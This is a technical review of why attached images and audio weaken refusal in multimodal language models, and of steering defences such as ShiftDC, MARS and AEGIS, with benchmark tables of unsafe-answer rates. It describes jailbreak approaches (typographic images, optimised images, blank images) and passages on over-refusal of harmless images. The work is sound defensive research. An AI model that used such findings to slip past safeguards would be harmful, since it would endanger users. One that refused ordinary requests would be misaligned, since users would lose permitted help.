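| Test | Text only | Standard training | With penalty |
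|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, related photograph | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| HADES, generated image | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| HADES, image optimised to provoke harmful answers | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench, lettering | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and lettering | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| FigStep, lettering | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
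| Average | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

The average unsafe rate falls by 5.6 points, which closes about 15% of the gap to the text-only backbone. Most of the improvement is on HADES, where the harmful request is in the typed text and the image interferes with refusal. The penalty makes little difference to this model on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, where the image carries the harmful request. It helps ShareGPT4V more, lowering its unsafe rate from 39.5% to 30.6% on average and from 46.9% to 35.1% on FigStep.

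The penalty lowered the average score on ten ordinary benchmarks only slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5. One of the larger drops was on reading text in images (58.2 to 55.6). So the safety gain probably doesn't come from the model losing its ability to use the image.

Results from a different alignment method, Huang and colleagues' MoCa, give some support to a causal link. MoCa adjusts the image vectors at every layer and was not designed for safety. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the unsafe rate on HADES photographs from 68.3% to 50.8% but raised the rate slightly on FigStep.

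Other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the size of the gap determines safety. The penalised LLaVA has a much smaller gap than ShareGPT4V (1.85 against 2.53), yet it gave harmful answers to more of the HADES requests with photographs (52.0% against 47.2%). Applying the penalty to the first three layers or to the last one, instead of to the backbone's input, lowered the unsafe rate only to about 63%, and on the generated images it raised the rate from 68.1% to around 70%. Yang and colleagues do not report how far these variants narrowed the gap, so they may not have narrowed it.

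### The layers that activate refusal

A single score for the whole model could miss a mismatch at the layers that matter for refusal, so Xu and colleagues looked for those layers and compared images with text there. They took 20,531 images in seven categories, including knives, guns, alcohol and pornography, generated a caption for each, and asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. Averaged over the categories, Qwen-VL-Chat refused 75% of the captions and 5% of the images. The corresponding rates were 33% and 1% for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, and 23% and 0.4% for InstructBLIP. Each model refused captions about as often as its original text-only backbone did, so visual training had not damaged refusal of text.

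To find where a refusal begins, they applied the logit lens at the last position and computed how much each word's probability gained from one layer to the next:

Dⱼ(word) = log(Pⱼ(word) / Pⱼ₋₁(word))

The refusal layer is the first layer at which a word of apology gains more log probability than any other word. If "sorry" rises from 0.001 to 0.05, it gains log 50, or 3.9, while a word that rises from 0.2 to 0.3 gains only 0.4. In each model, these layers formed a limited band, where attention from the last position to the harmful words was also highest. Blocking attention to the harmful words, five layers at a time, reduced refusals most in the same band. Xu and colleagues had told the models to reply "Sorry but I cannot" to harmful inputs, so the method may partly have located the layers involved in following this instruction.

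They then averaged the vectors at the image positions, did the same for the caption, and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages. In the refusal layers, it was well below CLIP's similarity for the same image-caption pairs, so they concluded that images and text are poorly aligned there. But cosine similarities from two different networks are not on the same scale. The untrained network in *Mind the Gap* gave almost any two images a similarity of 0.99, even though it had learned nothing about their content. A better baseline would be the similarity between an image and an unrelated caption at the same layer of the same model.

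They added the caption's average vector to every image position, again five layers at a time. The models refused more of the harmful images, especially when the change was in the refusal layers. This confirms that the backbone can refuse when suitable information appears at the image positions. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because the added vector also summarizes the harmful caption. Adding the average vector of a harmless caption would separate the two explanations, since it should also restore refusal if the image vectors only needed to be closer to the text region.

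Xu and colleagues also trained a model built on Mistral-7B, the backbone of LLaVA-1.6, with an objective that moves each image's vectors closer to those of its caption at every layer. It refused 21% of the harmful images on average, compared with 1% for LLaVA-1.6, and scored about as well as similar models on ordinary visual tasks. The model also receives a retrieved text related to the image, but this text alone does not explain the gain. Giving it to LLaVA-1.5 brought no significant improvement, and the new model was still safer than LLaVA-1.5 when the text was removed. Some of the gain may be over-refusal, because it is not obvious that a model should refuse to describe a picture of a cigarette or a glass of beer.

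This effect on harmful images is much larger than that of the pretraining gap penalty in LLaVA. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but matching each image to text with the same meaning throughout the backbone may matter more than bringing the image and text regions closer together at its input. Closer alignment may also transfer the text side's weaknesses to images along with its refusals, as *The Alignment Curse* (2026) argues for audio.

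### When a smaller gap does not help

Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, explain why earlier attempts to close the gap had helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They studied CLIP and a similar family of models, SigLIP, in 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and text vectors. Cancelling the average offset along that direction had different effects on three tasks:

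- In searches where the candidates were a mixture of images and text, it raised a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1 by 0.132. The original vectors had put candidates of the query's own kind first, whatever they were about.
- In ordinary searches, for example for an image that matches a caption, it lowered recall by 0.069.
- In classifying images, it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

Subtracting each modality's full average instead improved classification by 2.5 points, even though this also removes the offset. The effect of closing the gap therefore depends on the task and the method. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Naparstek and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a larger gap makes search results less stable under small changes to the vectors, a drawback separate from lower accuracy.

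Sharma and Saxena say that their account does not extend directly to models that generate text, but Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for one such model in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni the same reasoning questions as speech and as text. Shifting and rescaling the speech vectors at the input layer to match the mean and standard deviation of text lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 46.8%, while doing so at the last layer lowered it slightly, to 61.2%. The speech and text versions were similarly arranged in the middle layers, but in late layers the model still separated right from wrong answers differently for the two. Although the questions were harmless, these results are a reason not to treat closeness as proof that a model uses two inputs in the same way.

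Liu and colleagues' own test of their hypothesis concerned refusal directly. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 1.9% of one set of harmful requests unsafely as plain text, 61.5% with a harmless photograph attached, and 56.9% with a blank image, so most of the increase came from the presence of any image. They then corrected the activation at the last position in every layer:

h* = h(photograph) + h(text only) − h(meaningless image)

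This lowered the unsafe rate with photographs from 61.5% to 3.2%, which is good evidence that the shift in activations causes the unsafe answers on these requests. However, the correction does more than close a gap. If the photograph is blank, the first and last terms cancel and the model continues from its text-only activation, with which it had usually refused. But when Yang and colleagues applied a version with a shift computed from separate data, the average unsafe rate on their seven tests fell only from 50.4% to 45.2%, and on FigStep it rose from 59.0% to 62.8%.

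### Distance and direction

The distance between modalities is never negative, so it cannot explain why an image makes some models refuse less and others refuse more. Zhang and colleagues ran Pixtral-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B with the same serving setup, and a blank image still made Pixtral-12B give more harmful answers and Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more borderline questions.

The distance between averages leaves out the direction of a shift, which matters in the two-dimensional example from the first section. The refusal direction there was (0.6, 0.8), and the model refused when an activation's coordinate along it exceeded 3.9. Suppose that attaching an image adds (8, −6) to every activation. This shift has length 10, but its coordinate along the refusal direction is 8 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.8 = 0, so the model refuses the same requests as before. The earlier shift of (−3, −4) is half as long, yet it made the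 model answer both harmful requests. A shift of (3, 4) is also half as long, but it raises every activation's coordinate along the refusal direction by 5, so the model refuses the harmless requests too. Ranking the three shifts by the distance between averages would make the first look the worst, even though it doesn't change which requests the model refuses.

In real networks, later layers can turn a shift perpendicular to the refusal direction into one along it. Still, the part of the shift along the refusal direction should predict unsafe answers better than the shift's total length. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) provides some evidence for this, since images led to more harmful answers when the shift they caused pointed more directly towards the side of the activation space where safe requests lie.

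## Measuring how images and audio move inputs along the refusal direction

Researchers measure how much a modality shift affects refusal by computing a refusal direction from text and checking where image and audio inputs fall along it. If harmful images fall too low to trigger a refusal, the image may have moved harmful and harmless inputs down by the same amount, which a constant correction can fix. It may instead have pushed the two groups together until they overlap, and a constant correction can't separate them.

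### Projecting images onto a text direction

Researchers start by computing the refusal direction r̂ from harmful and harmless text requests, usually at the last position of one layer. They also need a zero point, and a natural choice is m, the point halfway between the averages for the two groups. Every input then has a coordinate:

s(h) = (h − m) · r̂

Researchers should first check the coordinate along the refusal direction on new text, because a direction that cannot separate unfamiliar harmful requests from harmless ones is no use for images. They then compute the same coordinate for harmful and harmless images or recordings, ideally ones that match the text in content.

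The shift is the distance that the midpoint between the harmful and harmless groups has moved from its place in text. To measure how well the groups remain separated, researchers can use the AUROC. If the coordinates in both groups follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it is

AUROC = Φ((μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

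Suppose harmful text has a coordinate near +6 on the refusal direction, harmless text has one near −6, and the model refuses anything above 0. If attaching an image shifts every input by −8, harmful inputs land near −2 and harmless ones near −14. The model then refuses nothing, although a threshold of −8 would still separate the two groups. Adding 8 to every coordinate restores the original behaviour.

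Suppose instead that the averages shrink to +1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 2. The AUROC falls to Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. With the threshold at 0, the model refuses 69% of the harmful inputs and 31% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to −1 raises these figures to 84% and 50%. Recentring does not help, because adding the same vector to every activation shifts every coordinate by the same amount, which preserves their order and leaves the AUROC along a fixed direction unchanged.

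Even when AUROC along the text direction is low, the activations for harmful and harmless images may differ along another direction, which a new probe trained on images could find. Researchers therefore need both measurements, but few studies report both.

### Blank images in LLaVA

The previous section described Liu and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also tested two other models built on the same family of backbones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful typed requests from VLSafe, a dataset whose images are harmless and not needed to answer the requests. The "noise" column is for the original photograph with random noise added, and the last two columns are for the original photograph after a correction.

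| Model | Text only | Photo | Blank | Noise | Shared correction | Individual correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9 | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7 | 31.8 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

In all three models, a blank image raises the unsafe rate about as much as a photograph does, and in the 13B model it raises it more. The effect is smaller on a set of 330 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusal. A blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on these prompts from 12.7% to 23.9%.

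The individual correction, described in the previous section, reverses the change that a meaningless image makes to each request's activation. For the shared correction, Liu and colleagues computed these changes on data they had set aside, extracted the main direction in which they vary, and applied this one vector to every request. It works nearly as well as the individual corrections, which suggests that an image displaces different requests in much the same way, as a shift would. The corrected LLaVA-1.5-7B kept most of its ability to answer ordinary questions, scoring 65.9% on the science test ScienceQA compared with 68.0% before, so it had not simply begun to refuse everything.

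Liu and colleagues did not compute a refusal direction, so their experiments do not establish which way the image moves an input along it. Their plots compare text with images rather than harmful requests with harmless ones. Their correction also reverses the whole shift, including any part unrelated to refusal. It worked best when they applied it at all 32 layers. Restricting it to layers 5 to 24 left LLaVA-1.5-7B with an unsafe rate of 16.9%, and doubling its strength made the model malfunction.

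*VLM-GUARD* (2025) uses text to find its directions, extracting the main ones in which the activations of 64 harmful and 64 harmless "how to" questions differ. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 15 of 100 harmful instructions without an image and to 34 with a blank image. On a two-dimensional plot, harmful and harmless requests formed largely separate groups without the image but overlapped when it was added. The paper attributes this change to the modality gap.

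The overlap in this plot cannot establish compression. The two axes show the directions in which the activations vary most. When half of the inputs have an image, one of those directions may mostly separate images from text, so the plot would show less of the difference between harmful and harmless inputs. Measuring the AUROC along the text direction would have settled whether compression occurred.

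VLM-GUARD's correction checks whether an activation has a positive coordinate along the main text direction and, if so, increases its component in the harm-related directions. This lowered the harmful answers with a blank image from 34 to 6. Since the correction applies only to activations with positive coordinates, the image had apparently not pushed most harmful requests below the correction's zero point. But the harmful answers to plain text also fell, from 15 to 4, so the correction does more than undo the effect of an image. The main results include no harmless requests, so it is hard to tell whether the check separates harmful requests from harmless ones or passes nearly all of both.

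### Images that look safer than their captions

Zou, Kang and colleagues came closest to the full procedure in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B using harmful and harmless instructions, each paired with a related image. For the text version of each input, they replaced the image with a caption that a vision-language model wrote with the instruction in its prompt.

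Probes were trained on each layer's activation at the last position. In the middle layers, probes trained on text were about 90% accurate on text but about 60% accurate on images. On images, they classified about 95% of the safe inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones, so most of their errors were unsafe inputs classified as safe. An image therefore seems to make a harmful request look safer to a classifier that learned from text to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones.

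A pure shift would explain those errors, but not why new probes trained on the image inputs reached only about 65% accuracy. In the example above, a new probe would have found the threshold at −8 and separated the groups perfectly. The low accuracy suggests that harmful and harmless inputs had also become mixed, and not only along the text direction, because the new probes could use any direction. Zou and colleagues emphasise the shift, but their results also suggest compression.

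They then tested whether the shift predicts unsafe answers. For several sets of harmful inputs, they computed the average shift from text to image and its cosine similarity with the direction from harmful to harmless text. The similarity was above 0.7 for inputs that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. It was also positive for requests with a blank image, so part of the shift comes from the presence of an image, whatever it shows.

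This relationship is weaker evidence than it appears because they sorted the first two sets by outcome. Those sets have unsafe-answer rates of 100% and 0% by definition, so only two other sets contribute to the correlation. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of a shift. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that harmless and jailbreak images shift activations along the same axis but by different amounts.

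Their correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction ŝ, which points from harmful to harmless text:

h* = h_image − ((h_image − h_caption) · ŝ) ŝ

Multiplying both sides by ŝ shows what this does to the coordinate:

h* · ŝ = h_caption · ŝ

ShiftDC sets an activation's coordinate along ŝ to that of the captioned version and leaves everything perpendicular to ŝ unchanged. If a harmful image lies at −2 and its captioned version at +5, the image moves to +5. Because each input gets its own correction, ShiftDC can repair compression as well as a shift, provided the captions separate the two groups, so its success isn't evidence for one fault over the other.

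The next table gives the percentage of MM-SafetyBench requests that each model failed to refuse, judged by keywords.

| Model | Text | Generated picture | Lettering | Lettering, with ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2 | 45.4 | 69.3 | 39.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2 | 37.8 | 60.5 | 32.1 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 43.3 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2 | 49.3 | 74.4 | 45.4 |

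Lettering raises the rate by 19 to 25 points, and ShiftDC brings it below the rate for text in every model. On FigStep, another test that uses lettering, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate from 62.4% to 8.5%. The method left scores on ordinary visual tasks nearly unchanged and raised false alarms on harmless inputs by at most 1.6 points.

Generated pictures, however, barely change refusal rates, and three of the five models refuse them slightly more often than text. If every image moved harmful requests towards the safe side by a similar amount, these pictures should have reduced refusal too. Refusal must also depend on what the image shows or how the request is divided between image and text.

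The caption may also account for part of the measured shift. It is written with knowledge of the user's request, so it may name a danger that is only implicit in the picture. "A bottle of bleach next to a baby's cup" makes the harm easier to recognise than the photograph does, so the photograph will look safer by comparison. ECSO has a model check its own answer and replace the image with a caption if the answer looks unsafe. It lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's FigStep rate to 9.7%, close to ShiftDC's 8.5%, so much of the benefit could come simply from having a caption. Zou and colleagues could test this by adding a caption's coordinate to text that describes the same scene less explicitly.

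### When harmful and harmless inputs move closer together

In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) focus their explanation on compression. They report that images and other non-text inputs reduce the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the text refusal direction, until the direction no longer reliably distinguishes them. Stronger drift, their term for the modality shift, was associated with weaker separation and more successful attacks.

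They then counteracted the estimated drift with a correction of fixed strength, which restored the separation and made the models safer. A constant correction cannot change the AUROC along a fixed direction at the layer where it is applied, but it can change the separation at later layers. Those layers are nonlinear, so they may map two recentred activations to very different outputs even if they mapped the originals to similar ones.

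Normalisation is one way this could happen. Most current language models rescale an activation to a standard size before passing it to a layer. Suppose two activations of length 100 differ by 5 along the refusal direction. After rescaling to length 1, they differ by 0.05. If a correction removes a large shared component and leaves both with length 10, the same difference becomes 0.5 after rescaling. A large shift in one layer could therefore weaken the harm signal in the next and cause part of the compression.

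This explanation would fit what Guo and colleagues call self-rectification, in which the model recovers its ability to recognise and refuse harmful inputs in the layers after the correction. Their method, ReGap, uses this recovery as a signal of how harmful the model estimates an input to be, and adjusts the correction to match. If the later layers can recover the distinction between harmful and harmless inputs, the activations still contained it, so calling the failure a collapse of the geometry makes it sound more final than it is.

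In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept text, images, video and sound. They built a dataset, AdvBench-Omni, to vary the kind of input separately from its meaning. They found that the refusal vector, the difference of means before scaling to length 1, becomes shorter in the middle layers, which they call mid-layer dissolution. They also found a refusal direction that the modalities share, so the vector seems to lose strength while the shared direction remains.

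A shorter vector can still separate harmful and harmless inputs equally well. If their averages shrink from ±6 to ±1 and the standard deviation shrinks from 2 to one third, the AUROC stays the same, and multiplying the signal by six restores the original values. If the standard deviation stays at 2, the two groups overlap more, and multiplying by six leaves that overlap in place because it also increases the spread.

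OmniSteer, the repair in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, extracts the shared direction and uses small trained modules to set how strongly it is added to each input. It raised the refusal rate for harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2% and largely preserved the models' general abilities. The modules can respond differently to harmful and harmless inputs, which is further evidence that the two remain distinguishable somewhere in the activations, but this does not show how much of the difference remains along the refusal direction. For audio alone, *SARSteer* reports that steering methods designed for text models fail because activations from spoken inputs are distributed very differently.

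### Recentring with plain coloured images

D'Incà and colleagues wanted to add refusal to multimodal models without collecting harmful images, so they computed the refusal direction from text. They started with 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and kept only the harmful ones that a model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They then asked the models to caption images from ViSU, a dataset that pairs safe images with unsafe ones.

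Their first attempt amplified the component of each activation along the refusal direction. In most layers this made the models refuse more unsafe images than safe ones, so a direction from text carries over to images to some extent. But it also caused many mistakes. Amplifying at layer 10 made Gemma 3 4B refuse 96.4% of the safe images.

The likely reason is that, as the first section mentioned, safe and unsafe images alike lay far towards the refusal side in Gemma 3. D'Incà and colleagues measured how well the direction told them apart with a separation score:

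Sep = average cos(h_unsafe, r̂) − average cos(h_safe, r̂)

The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The researchers concluded that a component common to all images masked the difference between safe and unsafe ones.

To estimate this component they used images of random plain colours, which show nothing safe or unsafe. They averaged the activations of these images at each layer and subtracted the average from every input:

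h_c = h − μ_coloured

After this step, unsafe images moved towards the text requests the model had refused, and safe images moved towards those it had answered. The separation score rose across layers in all three models.

This is consistent with the rule that recentring cannot improve separation, because the score uses cosine similarity, which divides an activation's coordinate along r̂ by its length. Suppose the coloured images have an average coordinate of 20, while a safe photograph has 18 and an unsafe one 23. If both photographs' activations have length 100, their cosines are 0.18 and 0.23, and the score is 0.05. Subtracting the average changes the coordinates to −2 and 3. If it also reduces both lengths to 10, the cosines become −0.2 and 0.3, and the score rises to 0.5 even though the coordinates are still 5 apart.

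So recentring helps by setting a better zero point, and the higher score does not show that it undid any compression. Before recentring, both photographs had positive coordinates, so any method that strengthens positive coordinates would push both towards refusal. Afterwards, only the unsafe photograph has a positive coordinate.

Their full method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering or MARS, relies on this zero point. It leaves an activation alone if h_c · r̂ is zero or negative, and otherwise changes it to

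h′ = h + ρ r̂

Here ρ is the distance from the recentred activation to the nearer of two recentred averages, one for the refused text and one for the answered text. The size of the push does not depend on how positive the coordinate is. Even an image barely above zero can get a large push, so a small error in the zero point can turn an answer into a refusal.

MARS chooses a layer using text alone. It favours layers where directions from two different sets of text agree, where new text lies nearest the correct average, and where harmless text lies well on the harmless side. The chosen layers were between 22 and 26 in the five models. During generation, MARS steers only the first token of the answer.

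The table shows the percentage of ViSU images that the models refused to caption. "Raw steering" is MARS without recentring.

| Model | Safe, original | Unsafe, original | Safe, raw steering | Unsafe, raw steering | Safe, MARS | Unsafe, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 7.3 | 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 | 11.2 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 10.3 | 70.4 |
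| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 97.9 | 2.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 | 22.9 | 5.3 | 66.4 | 0.6 | 51.1 |

Molmo2 shows the problem most clearly. With raw steering it refuses nearly everything, but after recentring it refuses 68.1% of unsafe images and 7.3% of safe ones. InternVL3.5 improves similarly. In both models, the images seem to have shifted towards refusal while safe and unsafe ones remained separable.

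In the two Qwen models, by contrast, raw steering already distinguishes safe from unsafe images. The gap in Qwen3-VL is 83 points, and recentring reduces it to 76, mainly lowering refusal of both groups. A shift towards refusal shared by safe and unsafe images is therefore a much smaller obstacle in some models than in others.

Eight coloured images gave nearly the same results as 128, which suggests the component they share is stable. Subtracting it also helped with videos, although it came from still images. On Video-SafetyBench, which pairs unsafe videos with harmless-sounding requests, MARS raised refusal from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL and from 28.8% to 69.2% in Molmo2, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. On HADES images with a neutral instruction, refusal increased in all five models, for example from 17.9% to 59.2% in Gemma 3 and from 16.7% to 88.3% in InternVL3.5.

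Scores on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, stayed almost the same in four models. In Qwen3.5 they fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, a drop that D'Incà and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. With MARS, however, the same model refused only 0.6% of ViSU's safe images. Plain colours may be a poor zero point for diagrams with exam questions, even if they are a reasonable one for photographs to caption.

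D'Incà and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting an average assumes a linear effect, which may not hold everywhere. MARS also needs a backbone that has learned to refuse. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, but a direction based on those 33 still raised its refusal rate by 32 points on HADES and 28 points on unsafe ViSU images.

### Why the studies disagree about the sign

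Zou and colleagues found that images move inputs towards the side the model treats as safe, while D'Incà and colleagues found that images move them towards refusal. The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect their results.

| | Zou and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models with published geometry | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B, InternVL3.5 8B |
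| Layers | Middle layers, with a plot of layer 15 | Scores across all layers; steering at layers 22 to 26 |
| Position | Last input token | Last input token, which opens the assistant's turn |
| Text used for the direction | Harmful and harmless | Refused and answered |
| Task | Follow an instruction about an image | Caption an image |
| Reference point | The same request with a caption | The origin, then the average coloured image |

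The difference in reference points could produce opposite signs for a single activation. Suppose that, measured from the origin, the average coordinate along the refusal direction is 10 for harmless text and 22 for harmful text, which puts the midpoint at 16. A harmful image has a coordinate of 12, and its captioned version has 21. The image's cosine with the refusal direction is positive, so by that measure it leans towards refusal. But compared with its captioned version, the image has shifted 9 units towards harmless text, which puts it on the harmless side of the midpoint.

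A scale based on text avoids this problem. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets the average of harmless text at 0 and the average of harmful text at 1, which would put the image in the example at (12 − 10) / (22 − 10), or about 0.17. In the upper layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B, harmful requests to locate something in an image lay closer to 0 on this scale than matching questions about it. Both kinds of request included an image, so this difference comes from the task. This suggests that asking for captions in one study and following instructions in the other could also have affected where the inputs lay.

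The reference point may not explain the whole disagreement. D'Incà and colleagues' plot of Gemma 3 includes the refused and answered text, and they describe both groups of images as falling on the refusal side there too. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort positions, but the plot is some evidence that the images' shift toward refusal is not only an effect of measuring from the origin.

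The two studies may also measure different directions. Zou and colleagues' direction may represent harmfulness more than refusal, because harmful text includes requests that the model would answer, and these can be numerous in a weakly trained model such as LLaVA. The token from which a direction is taken also matters. In the text models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, *HARC* (2026) takes the harmfulness direction from the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the tokens that follow it. The similarity between the two directions varies by layer and, in Llama, is lowest in the late layers. An image could therefore lower an input's coordinate along one direction and raise it along the other.

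The models probably differ too. A blank image made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer far more harmful requests, which fits a shift towards compliance, but it made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more borderline requests, as Zhang and colleagues found. The choice of reference point can't explain these opposite changes in behaviour. In half of the models that Li and colleagues tested, an image hardly changed refusal of harmful text, so any shift there was evidently too small to affect refusal or was in a different direction.

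It is harder to explain why activations on the refusal side so rarely lead to refusal. Without steering, Gemma 3 refused 0.1% of the safe images and 18.2% of the unsafe ones, although the activations for both groups lay on that side. Later layers may respond to how much an activation differs from what is usual for images, so a high coordinate would mean little by itself. The text direction may also not control refusal at that layer when the input is an image. Projection alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

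To compare the models directly, researchers could run LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on the same harmful and harmless requests, each with no image, a blank image and a related photograph. They would measure positions at every layer on the scale from 0 to 1, using separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. If the blank image lowered LLaVA's refusal coordinate and raised Qwen3-VL's, the disagreement would reflect a real difference between the models. If it lowered the refusal coordinate in both models, Qwen3-VL's extra refusals would need another explanation.

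## Telling unrecognised harm from recognised harm that is not refused

A model that answers a harmful recording may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. The recording's coordinate along the refusal direction can be low in either case, so researchers separately measure how well the harm can be decoded from each layer's activations and how far those activations lie along the refusal direction.

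### The two-curve test

The first measurement is a recognition curve. At each layer, researchers train a linear probe on the last input position to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, then plot its AUROC on new inputs. "Recognised" here means only that a probe can tell the two groups apart.

The second is a refusal curve. Researchers apply the logit lens at each layer and add up the probability of every token in a set R of refusal openers:

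qₖ = Σ Pₖ(t), summed over all tokens t in R

Here Pₖ(t) is the probability that layer k assigns to token t. If both curves stay low, the model has probably not recognised the harm, and the fault may lie in the encoder, the connector or the path through the backbone. If the recognition curve rises and the refusal curve stays near zero, the model has a recognition-refusal gap. A modality shift can produce the same pattern (see the first section).

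The test can also misclassify weak recognition as a gap, because AUROC depends on how the scores of two groups rank, not on how strong the signal is. Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for harmless requests, 3 for harmful requests that the model answers, and 10 for harmful requests that it refuses, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The AUROC for the answered harmful requests against the harmless ones is 0.98, although the answered requests average less than a third of the refused requests' score. If the model refuses only when the score is above 5, it answers these requests because it recognises their harm too weakly. Researchers can detect this only if they also run the probe on harmful requests that the model refuses.

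### Two signals in text models

The test assumes that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for this in text models by comparing activations at two token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's markers, they grouped by whether the model refused, and harmful instructions that the model accepted grouped with accepted harmless ones.

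Steering along the direction from either position can make a model refuse a harmless instruction. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to which the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not, because "No" counts as a refusal token in this test, so steering towards refusal tokens would favour "No" even if the judgement had changed.

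Weng, He and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, using 18 pairs of text models. Each pair consists of a base model and the same model after post-training, which includes training to refuse. They measured how much each attention or MLP step adds to the evidence for refusal, E. Much like the refusal margin, E compares the model's scores for refusal and compliance tokens. If an MLP step raises E by 3 for harmful prompts and by 0.5 for harmless ones, its harm-selective contribution is the difference, 2.5.

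Harmfulness was already readable in the base models, and post-training did not make it systematically more readable. But the MLPs' harm-selective contribution increased in all 18 pairs. The median share of positive contributions from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Weng and colleagues also compared refusal words with 16 control vocabularies and found that the MLPs favoured refusal words by a factor of 4.2 after post-training, compared with 1.1 before.

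These results make a high recognition curve less surprising. A multimodal model built on a text backbone will probably have a readable harm signal even if its refusal training was poor, as long as the image or recording conveys the request clearly enough.

Some successful jailbreaks also weaken the model's recognition of harm. The most successful attack that Weng and colleagues compared produced the weakest recognition scores. Two others left recognition stronger but still produced little evidence for refusal. *HARC* also reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction before the model begins its answer.

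### Harmful recordings that audio models answer

Liao and colleagues applied the two-curve test to Qwen2-Audio, VITA-1.5, Ultravox v0.5, Phi-4-Multimodal, Voxtral Small and Gemma 4 E4B. Their harmful recordings came from three jailbreak benchmarks and included distorted sound, several languages, disguised wording and conversations between several speakers. They found the gap in all six models.

However, they built the probe's dataset from harmful recordings that had produced unsafe answers and harmless ones that had produced safe answers, so a low probability of refusal is partly a result of this selection. The informative finding is that the probe could still separate the two groups, which it could not have done if the models had lost all trace of the difference.

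The refusal curve is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Liao and colleagues average the probability of refusal openers over all the tokens of an answer, so a model that is certain to begin a 50-token refusal with "Sorry" and gives such words no probability afterwards would average only 0.02. They don't report the curve for harmful recordings that the undefended models refused, which would show how high it goes when a model refuses.

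Their repair, AEGIS, tries to connect the two signals. A small network, called the risk gate, reads the last input position at a middle layer and estimates a risk g between 0 and 1. If g exceeds a threshold, small trained adapters change the activations in the late layers:

h′ = h + α · g · B(A(h))

A and B are the adapter's two small matrices, and α sets the strength of the change. The original model stays fixed. Over the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the average unsafe rate fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. When Liao and colleagues left the tested benchmark out of training, the average fell only to 2.6%, and some individual results were weaker. Voxtral Small still answered 10.3% of one unfamiliar benchmark unsafely, down from 18.9%, and 13.2% of another, down from 22.8%.

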